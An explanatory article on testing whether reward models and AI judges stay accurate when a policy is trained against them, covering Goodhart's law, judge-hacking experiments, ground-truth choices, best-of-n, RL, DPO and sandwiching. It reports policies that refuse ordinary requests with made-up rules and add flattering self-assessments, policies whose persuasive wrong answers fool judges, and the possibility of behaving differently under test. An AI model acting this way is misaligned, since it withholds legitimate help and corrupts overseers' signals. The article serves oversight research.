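# Measuring whether oversight signals hold up when a policy is trained against them

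## What it means for an oversight signal to hold up under training

An oversight signal is any score or verdict on an AI model's outputs that developers use to train or check the model. Examples include human ratings, the scores of a neural network trained to imitate those ratings, and the grades one language model gives another's answers. Developers depend on these signals wherever no exact check exists, including for mathematical proofs, partly correct work and most open-ended questions.

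An oversight signal holds up under training if it stays accurate on the outputs a model learns to produce when trained against it. Every signal makes mistakes, and developers usually count them by running the signal on a fixed set of outputs whose quality they already know. As the model learns to score well, it produces more of whatever the signal scores highly, including outputs that the signal overrates. After enough training, the model may no longer produce outputs like those in the fixed set, so a signal that judged 92% of that set correctly may be less accurate on the new outputs.

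### The parts of a training run

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. *Definitions*, the glossary of a textbook on the subject, defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible outputs. For any prompt, some outputs are more likely than others, and training shifts these probabilities.

A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. To train it, developers have people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, then adjust the network until the chosen output tends to get the higher score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding ten to every score wouldn't change the predicted preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then have the policy answer many prompts, each time making the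 high-scoring outputs more likely.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the person in the first step. In *Constitutional AI*, the 2022 paper that introduced the term, Anthropic researchers had a language model decide which of two outputs was better and trained the reward model on those decisions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. That bias matters here because a policy can learn to exploit it if it is consistent.

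An AI judge is a language model that grades outputs directly, for instance by answering whether a solution is correct. Current systems use judges in training as well as in evaluation. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese language model, replaced reward models that return only a number with the policy itself, which judges outputs using written rubrics. The policy is trained to judge and to answer together. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that the DeepSeek report does not state whether the judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are good.

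Developers can also use a signal without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs for a prompt, score them all and keep the top one. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. The selected outputs differ from the policy's ordinary ones, so best-of-n also puts pressure on the signal, and this pressure increases with n.

The usual measure of how far outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) if every output the trained policy produces has become about 2.7 times as likely as before. It measures only distance, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling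 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy raise it without affecting the policy's score or quality.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players on height alone. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks its link to the goal.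 In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals causes the breakdown.

For reward models the difference between regressional and extremal failure has practical consequences, and a small model by Gao and colleagues makes it exact. Let an output's score be its true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

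points of real quality. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores two points above average is one point better. The improvement is smaller than it looks, but more selection never makes things worse. When true quality rises at first and then falls as training goes on, which is what they observed, noise of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation.

They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant, and use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons used to train the reward model, it may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A policy trained against it will soon write answers longer than any in those comparisons. Testing the reward model on the original comparisons could not reveal the mistake, because longer answers really were better there.

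### Accuracy on a fixed test set and accuracy under optimization

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. The developers then train the policy to produce answers the judge accepts. After training, the policy is still right half the time, but its wrong answers are much more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 90% of them.

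| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10% | 90% |
| All answers that the judge accepts | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90% | 51% |
| Judge's accuracy on the policy's current answers | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Judge's accuracy on the original test set | 92.5% | 92.5% |

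The judge now passes nearly all of the policy's answers, up from about half, but the policy is no better than before. An answer the judge accepted used to be very probably right, whereas its acceptance is now almost no evidence of correctness. The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on a benchmark, because the judge has not changed and so performs exactly as before on the old test set.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula that separates the sources of the error. The judge-truth gap, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right, equals

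(share wrong × false positive rate) − (share right × false negative rate),

where the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. In the example the gap grows from 2.5 to 42.5 percentage points, all of it through the false positive rate. The formula also shows how a small gap can mislead. Before training, the wrong answers that the judge let through and the right ones that it turned away partly cancelled out.

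Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured something close to a jump from 10% to 90%. Wang trained a language model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, using a model six times its size as the judge. The judge was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. After 150 training steps, it accepted 91% of the policy's answers to problems kept out of training, up from 57%, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, only about 27% of the answers it accepted at the end were right. Among wrong answers sampled during training, the false positive rate rose from 27% to 86%.

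This small policy did not improve detectably when Wang rewarded truly correct answers either, so the judge is not the only reason for the lack of progress. In Zhou's experiment, which has a cleaner control, a language model graded its own answers and trained on the grades. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the reference answer, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model made fewer errors for the judge to accept, and the gap was much smaller.

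In Wang's set-up, the policy writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. When the policy cannot solve a problem, all eight answers are wrong, so training makes the wrong answers that the judge rates higher more likely. In one example, an answer correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A larger judge accepted it with a score of 0.82.

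Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the policy does get better at what the signal rewards, even on new examples, but the signal never quite matched the goal. Testing on new problems, the usual precaution against overfitting, therefore gives no protection if the same judge grades the answers, and Wang's acceptance figures come from new problems.

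### The criterion

A signal is adequate for training only if it remains accurate on the outputs that training against it produces. A judge that accepts or rejects answers must still accept most right ones and reject most wrong ones, and a reward model must still rank better outputs above worse ones. How much decline in accuracy is tolerable depends on what the policy is for.

Two works describe the same requirement as a problem of shifting data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs and then scores a policy that moves further and further from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting mismatch the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the data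 it learned from and how well it does so on the optimized policy's outputs. The criterion concerns the second, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures the first.

A signal is therefore adequate only for a given policy, on a given range of tasks, up to a given amount of optimization pressure. The experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor shows a signal that held up, and also where it began to weaken. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on competition mathematics, rewarding each answer with the probability a much larger judge gave to its being correct. They also checked every answer against the key but kept the results out of the reward, so that they could serve as a separate measure of correctness. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as the 76.9% reached by training on the answer key itself, while a random reward produced no significant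 gain. As the policy's answers changed, the judge's stated probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points for a version of the judge that used the same underlying model but read off its probabilities in the ordinary way.

When training used only problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, with an average stated probability of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. The policy still improved, but by less. Both authors work for the company that built the judge, and 100 steps is a short run. The result is good evidence for that judge at that amount of training, but a developer who planned to train for ten times as long would have to test again.

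The test also has to evaluate the signal that the developers will use. If they retrain the reward model while training the policy, testing one frozen copy leaves out part of the procedure. The same is true when the judge and policy are one network and change together, as in *DeepSeek-V4*.

### What the criterion presumes

Testing a signal this way requires a measure of the truth that is not used in the reward. If that measure is doubtful, any conclusion about the signal is doubtful too.

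A policy can exploit a signal's errors without intending to deceive anyone, because it produces many outputs during training and those that score well are reinforced. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came upon this pattern and kept apologizing. Its rewards rose, and training eventually collapsed. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Neither behaviour requires the policy to understand the reward model. Even quite weak policies can therefore expose a signal's errors, so small experiments are worth running.

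A pass shows only that the signal held up on the outputs the policy produced during the test. If the policy could recognize a test and behave differently elsewhere, the signal might track the truth perfectly during the test and still fail later. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture a related problem, policies that actively manipulate the signal, because they considered their GPT-3-family models too weak to do so. They warned that their findings might break down once models became capable enough. Their assumption was reasonable for GPT-3, but anyone testing a far more capable policy needs separate evidence that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

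## Choosing a ground truth to compare the signal with

Testing a signal requires a ground truth, which is a separate measure of quality. Testers can use a larger reward model, an answer check that they keep out of the reward, human experts with enough time, or a panel of stronger AI judges. All of these make mistakes, and a test cannot detect an error that the ground truth shares with the signal.

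### The options and what they cost

Human preference labels are the obvious ground truth, but a test needs many of them because the effects are small and testers must measure them at many points in training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the outputs with the gold one. They defined true quality as the gold model's score, so they could measure it as often as they liked and fit curves to the results.

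Using a gold reward model as the ground truth has two weaknesses. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so a small one and the gold one may share errors that a person would not make. The design also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. In an earlier experiment with human raters, for instance, a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

In mathematics and code, testers can compare final answers with a key or run programs against test cases. Agnihotri and Kapoor used an answer key, and Zhou used reference answers. Once the tasks exist, checking each output costs almost nothing, and a persuasive argument can't change the result. But few tasks can be checked this way, and checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning and lets lucky guesses pass.

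Experts can judge a much wider range of work, but they are slow and expensive. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Its participants, who were not specialists, earned at least $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, 100 answers with a full reading for each would cost $500 to $1,000, and doctors or lawyers would charge far more.

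A panel of stronger AI judges is cheaper. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) paid about $100 to $133 each for two of their three reference judges to grade 1,000 answers to medical questions, compared with less than a dollar for the cheap judges they favoured for training. They caution that a majority vote of such models is not ground truth. Two models may agree that a response is balanced when an expert would disagree with both, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out. Plesner and colleagues also report a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no stronger than the system it grades can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

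### Three requirements

The ground truth must be independent of the signal, harder to fool, and valid on the unusual outputs that training produces.

A ground truth is independent of the signal if the two do not make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers will score higher on both. Testers can also lose independence by using the ground truth to select a policy. If they save twenty versions of the policy during training and keep the one with the best gold score, they have applied a mild form of best-of-n to the gold model, and that version's gold score will be somewhat too high. They need fresh prompts, and preferably another kind of check, for the final measurement.

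A larger model may be no harder to fool than a smaller one. To check a proposed ground truth, testers can train a policy against the signal until it exploits some error, have people label the outputs, and see whether the ground truth rejects the ones they labeled bad. This also tests whether the ground truth is valid on unusual outputs.

### A policy that fooled its gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a gold judge falls short of these requirements. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to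 do from the gold judge's written reasoning.

On a fixed test set, non-reasoning and reasoning judges looked about equally good. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score their outputs on 1,000 held-out instructions. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the highest possible score from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. In this half of the experiment, the gold scores showed that the training judges' scores had become unreliable.

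When policies were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read about a hundred outputs of one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests, justifying the refusals with rules it had made up, and adding favourable assessments of its own response. The gold judge accepted the refusals as correct and gave them high scores, so the scores alone made the reasoning judges appear to hold up under training.

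The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which another model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. It won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, ranking above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the harder technical prompts, but a second policy, trained against a judge that compares outputs in pairs, scored 86% on them with similar tricks. Policies that started from the other two models did less well, so a test with a single starting policy could easily have missed the problem.

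The gold judge's prompt included instructions to look for outputs crafted to win high scores and to rate them very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular trick, but the judge still missed it.

Part of the reason for this result is probably that the reasoning judges weren't independent of the gold judge. When the 4-billion-parameter judge was trained without the gold judge's written reasoning, it still agreed with the gold judge almost as well (85.1, down from 85.9), but policies trained against it no longer earned high gold scores. Learning to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may have given the reasoning judges the same weaknesses, so that outputs that exploited those weaknesses also scored well with the gold judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also overrated the outputs and had no part in the training.

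A falling gold score is good evidence that a signal has failed, but a rising one does not prove that the signal has held up, because the policy may have learned to raise both scores without improving.

Reading a few outputs would have been enough here, because the refusals were obviously absurd. Testers don't need to read many outputs to find a common trick. If a trick appears in a share *p* of outputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a sample of 30 will miss a trick that affects one in ten only about 4% of the time. A good time to read some is when the gold score suddenly accelerates, as it did after step 700. Subtler tricks may get past a human reader, so it helps to add a second kind of check. Counting how often the policy refuses harmless requests would have exposed the trick in this case. A few hundred test questions with known answers probably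 would have too, because a refusal cannot match an answer key. A second language model is a weaker safeguard, as the benchmark result shows.

### Errors in the ground truth

Programs that compare answers with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, reports that these programs accept on average 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these mistakes to differences in language, formatting and notation between the answer and the key.

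Such errors can make a good judge look bad. Suppose the policy is right on 70% of problems, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones. It will mark 37% of all answers wrong, but about 19% of those will be right. A flawless judge would accept them, so its recorded false positive rate would be 19%. On the answers in that audit, a flawless judge's recorded rate would be 38.5%.

The errors can also create a false trend. If training changes how the policy writes its answers, so that the checker recognizes 80% of the correct ones instead of 90%, measured accuracy drops from 63% to 56% even though the policy still answers 70% of the questions correctly. A policy that only learns the expected format will seem to improve. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

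Testers can correct for this by rereading a sample of rejected answers from the start and end of training. They should spread the sample over many problems, because a checker that fails on one answer to a problem tends to fail on others. The survey gives a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same problem, though the problems' difficulty may account for some of it. At that correlation, eight answers to one problem give less information than two independent ones. Answers on which the checker and an AI judge disagree are also worth reading, since the two tend to fail for different reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites findings that rule-based checkers make mistakes over notation, whereas policies learn to exploit AI judges.

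The answer key itself may be wrong. In a sample of tasks that require writing a database query, 62% had annotation errors, according to the same survey.

Expert judgments are a difficult ground truth because experts disagree. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had human experts and an AI judge compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, which was more often than two experts agreed with each other, and it matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the true rate behind the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Still, if experts differ this much, one expert's verdicts are not enough to tell whether a judge is 70% or 90% accurate. Testers should use several experts per output and report how often they agree. Taking a majority vote reduces the noise from individual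 experts but does not remove a bias they all share.

### Tasks without known answers

Testing an oversight signal requires tasks with known answers, but developers rely on these signals most when nobody knows the answer. A judge that holds up on competition mathematics may not hold up on long research reports.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognizing a bus in a picture. On others their judgment is systematically wrong, and the paper's main example is deciding how much an experiment shows about the safety of a future AI system. Training on human approval on these tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so approval cannot serve as the ground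 truth. Developers could instead train on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over, but they would have to predict whether it does, because they cannot grade the result.

Results on tasks with known answers are still useful, though failures are more informative than successes. If a judge starts accepting wrong answers to school mathematics under optimization pressure, we have little reason to trust it with an argument about safety. If it does well, it may be because it can solve the problems itself and compare results. On a question it cannot solve, it has to rely more on how convincing the answer sounds. The most informative test tasks are therefore ones the judge cannot solve but the testers can check.

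Specialists who cannot say which option is right can sometimes say that a particular one is wrong, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these partial answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that picks the excluded option 10% of the time is then wrong about 30% of the time. If the policy drifted during training toward wrong options that no specialist could exclude, this estimate would be too low, so testers would have to check whether the exclusions are spread evenly across the wrong options.

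### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so that it is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group supervises the model with whatever tools the researchers want to test, and the experts only check the result at the end. The supervisors are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, but the experts can still find the supervisors' mistakes.

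Researchers don't always need to recruit two groups. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. Similarly, in the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes for each question about a story that takes at least fifteen minutes to read, and let them question an AI assistant that had the full text. A second group answered specialized exam questions with the assistant's help.

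| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% (estimate) | 94% |

Participants working with the assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone, but still much worse than the experts. They were also too confident. When the combined answer of four participants had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading test. The researchers had to drop one of the five people in each group because that person scored better unaided than the assistant did, and so was not a weaker overseer.

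This experiment measured supervision without optimization pressure, because nobody trained the assistant on the participants' answers. To test whether a signal holds up, testers would train a policy on rewards from the weaker overseer, and experts would grade samples from several stages of the run without feeding their grades back to that policy. Testers would then compare it with a second policy trained on the experts' grades to see how much the weaker supervision reduced performance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this gap between non-expert and expert supervision as the measure of an oversight method.

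The overseer can also be an AI judge weaker than the policy, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Wang's judge failed even though it was larger than the policy.

Cotra expects methods that work in several sandwiched domains to have a good chance of working once no expert can check the result, but is very unsure. One commenter objected that people largely agree on what good medical advice is, so success there is weak evidence about questions where the standards themselves are disputed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Testers should therefore repeat a sandwiching test with progressively weaker overseers, because a result at one capability gap between overseer and system does not show how quickly the signal fails as the gap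 widens.

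## Applying optimization pressure and measuring how much was applied

Once testers have a ground truth, they need outputs that the signal scores unusually highly. They can get these through best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse outputs. These methods differ in how much compute they need and which of the signal's errors they expose, so a signal that holds up under one may fail under another.

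### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is the natural place to start because it needs no training. Testers sample *n* outputs, take the one the signal ranks highest, and compare its true quality with that of an ordinary output. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends the method for such studies because it works reliably and is easy to analyse. Even small values of *n* have an effect. In OpenAI's work, best-of-4 clearly made people like the answers more.

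Testers can also calculate the pressure without measuring it. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the share of possible outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-n selects that output if the other *n* − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability *u*^(*n*−1). Since any of the *n* draws could be the one selected, best-of-n makes the output *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. The formula is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs.

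| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores one fresh output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many outputs. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 per prompt, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion.

The formula assumes that the policy rarely writes the same output twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it gives only an upper bound on the true KL. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The better output can at most double in probability, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. They show that the formula is accurate if *n*² times the probability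 of the most likely output is far below 1. This usually holds for long answers but not for multiple-choice questions. For other cases, they offer an estimator that uses the starting policy's probability for each winning output.

A judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" causes a similar problem. If it accepts half of the policy's outputs, best-of-n can only pick an accepted one, and the pressure again cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Testers therefore need a finer score, such as the probability the judge gives to "correct".

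Best-of-n can only reveal a signal's errors on outputs that the starting policy already produces. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the signal. A sample of 16 outputs will include the trick about 0.2% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 10% of the time. Best-of-n also never makes an output more than *n* times as likely, however high its score.

### Scores for every smaller n from one batch

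Testers usually want to measure true quality at many values of *n*. Drawing new outputs for each value would be wasteful, because each set of *n* outputs yields only one winner. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, gives a better method, in which testers draw one large batch of *N* outputs per prompt and average the best-of-n result over every possible subset of size *n*.

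They don't have to list the subsets. They sort the batch from the lowest signal score to the highest. The output in position *i* wins a subset if the other *n* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 outputs below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The estimate is the sum of the outputs' true quality scores, each multiplied by this share. With a batch of four and *n* = 2, the shares from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

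The estimate is unbiased for every *n* up to *N*, but it becomes noisier as *n* approaches *N* because it then depends on a few top outputs, and on only one when *n* = *N*. Testers can reduce the noise by using more prompts or by drawing a batch several times larger than the largest *n* they care about. If experts supply the ground truth, testers can save money by having them grade only a random sample of outputs, drawn in proportion to each output's share.

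*WebGPT* used this method to predict human preferences, measuring quality with a second reward model trained on separate data. The predictions were good up to *n* = 64. The researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger values, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reach outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, because each update builds on the last. If the policy produces 512 outputs per training step, a trick that appears once in 10,000 outputs will turn up about every 20 steps. When the trick scores well, the update makes it more likely, so it turns up again sooner. The policy can also apply a trick learned on one prompt to others, which best-of-n cannot do because it treats each prompt separately.

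Training a policy against a signal with reinforcement learning is the most realistic test if developers will use the signal that way, but it is also the most expensive. Testers need access to the policy's weights and must pay for a full training run for each signal and each setting they compare. The result can also depend on details such as the learning rate.

A single run can still miss failures because the policy may never happen to write an output that would expose them. When training rewards outputs for beating their group's average, as in Wang's experiment, a group whose outputs all receive the same score exerts no optimization pressure.

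### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of output pairs in which a person or an AI judge has marked the better output. It needs no separate reward model and no new outputs during training. For each pair, training increases the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with both measured against the starting policy. A smaller value of the setting β allows the policy to move further from the starting policy.

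True quality can fall under this method too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two close relatives at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality generally rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. In the runs with the loosest limits on this movement, quality often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. For DPO, how well the policy learned to rank the pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, so testers cannot rely on the training statistics.

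To test a signal with direct preference optimization (DPO), testers have it choose the better output in each pair. The test takes little compute, but the signal never scores the outputs that the policy learns to write, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the signal's errors on them. A fall in output quality is also hard to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to DPO's objective, which under-constrains the policy, so quality might fall even with perfect labels. The test is sensible for developers who plan to train with DPO, but it is a poor substitute for testing with reinforcement learning.

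### Measures of pressure

KL divergence works well for comparing runs that use the same method, but not for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or overoptimization. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A signal that holds up under 10 nats of reinforcement learning may therefore have faced much less pressure than one that holds up under 10 nats of best-of-n.

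Some of the additional KL may be unrelated to the reward. If a policy used eight opening phrases equally often and training leaves it with one, KL rises by log 8, or 2.1 nats, even if the choice of phrase makes no difference to the signal or to a reader. Conversely, a small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

Proofs cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) seem to contradict this by showing that best-of-n becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning under a KL limit. But those proofs concern the best policy possible within the limit, and an actual training run can use up KL without finding that policy.

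The signal's own score is a better measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against this score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in score for the same gain in quality, but it reached a higher peak quality. The score has no common unit, so testers comparing two reward models must first put their scores on the same scale. The score is also useless once it reaches its maximum, because the policy can keep changing while the score stays the same. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score.

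Training steps are the most convenient measure for deciding when to stop a run if the test and the real run use the same settings. If the batch sizes differ, the number of rewarded outputs is more informative. A run of 150 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt rewards 76,800 outputs, each a chance to discover an error in the oversight signal. This count doesn't measure how strongly each reward changes the policy, so testers should report it with the learning rate and the KL divergence.

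### Whether best-of-n can stand in for training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-n to study debate, a method in which AI models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies. Developers would train the proposer to win, so the researchers wanted to know whether solutions that win more often are also correct more often.

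The study used 28 questions, a mix of programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean, all of which a computer can check. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost $500 per question. Judging with a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, added about $3.

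The researchers then applied best-of-n to both critiques and solutions. For each solution, they calculated the judge's average score when the critic picked the most damaging of *m* critiques. They used these averages to select the best of *n* solutions and checked whether it was correct. By reusing the samples they already had, they could vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

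Without a critic, the proposer's programs won more often but were correct less often as selection increased. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and eliminated the decline on the programming problems. A rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Choosing stronger critiques made no clear difference overall, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

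One published example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge the method. A program used a wrong formula for the expected length of a random walk. A weak critique missed the mistake, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tested a small case, for which the formula gives 6 steps, and stated that the right answer was 4. The judge then lowered that probability to zero. The right answer is 5, so the judge reached the correct verdict based on a faulty calculation.

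Gould and colleagues call success under best-of-n necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. The claim that it is not sufficient is well founded, because best-of-n cannot find tricks that are too rare to sample, and it cannot show whether a policy would learn one trick that fools the judge on every question. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to refuse requests and praise its own refusals. A best-of-n test would probably have missed this trick, since the starting model would seldom have written anything similar.

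If selecting answers by a signal makes them worse, training on that signal will usually make the policy's answers worse too, but there are exceptions. Best-of-20 depends heavily on how the signal ranks the very best-scoring outputs, whereas early training depends more on whether good outputs score higher on average. A signal could therefore fail under best-of-20 and still support a short training run. Failure under best-of-n is still a good reason to fix the signal before training on it, and a pass is a reason to go on to a training run.

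### Controls for a training test

A training test should include several runs with different random seeds, because it is partly luck whether a policy finds a trick. If a signal fails in one run out of three, testers will miss the problem 67% of the time with a single run and 13% of the time with five. Even five clean runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Testers should also vary the starting policy, because Liu and colleagues' results differed greatly between starting models.

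At least one run should use the ground truth as its reward and keep everything else the same. If accuracy stagnates in that run too, the signal may not be the cause, as the small policy in Wang's experiment showed. This control works best when the ground truth is an answer key or a test program. If it is a gold reward model, the policy in the control run may learn to exploit it, and testers will need another check to detect that.

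The test should last at least as long as the real run, in both steps and rewarded outputs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a 500-step test would have ended before the gold score accelerated. If developers later extend the real run, they need to extend the test too.

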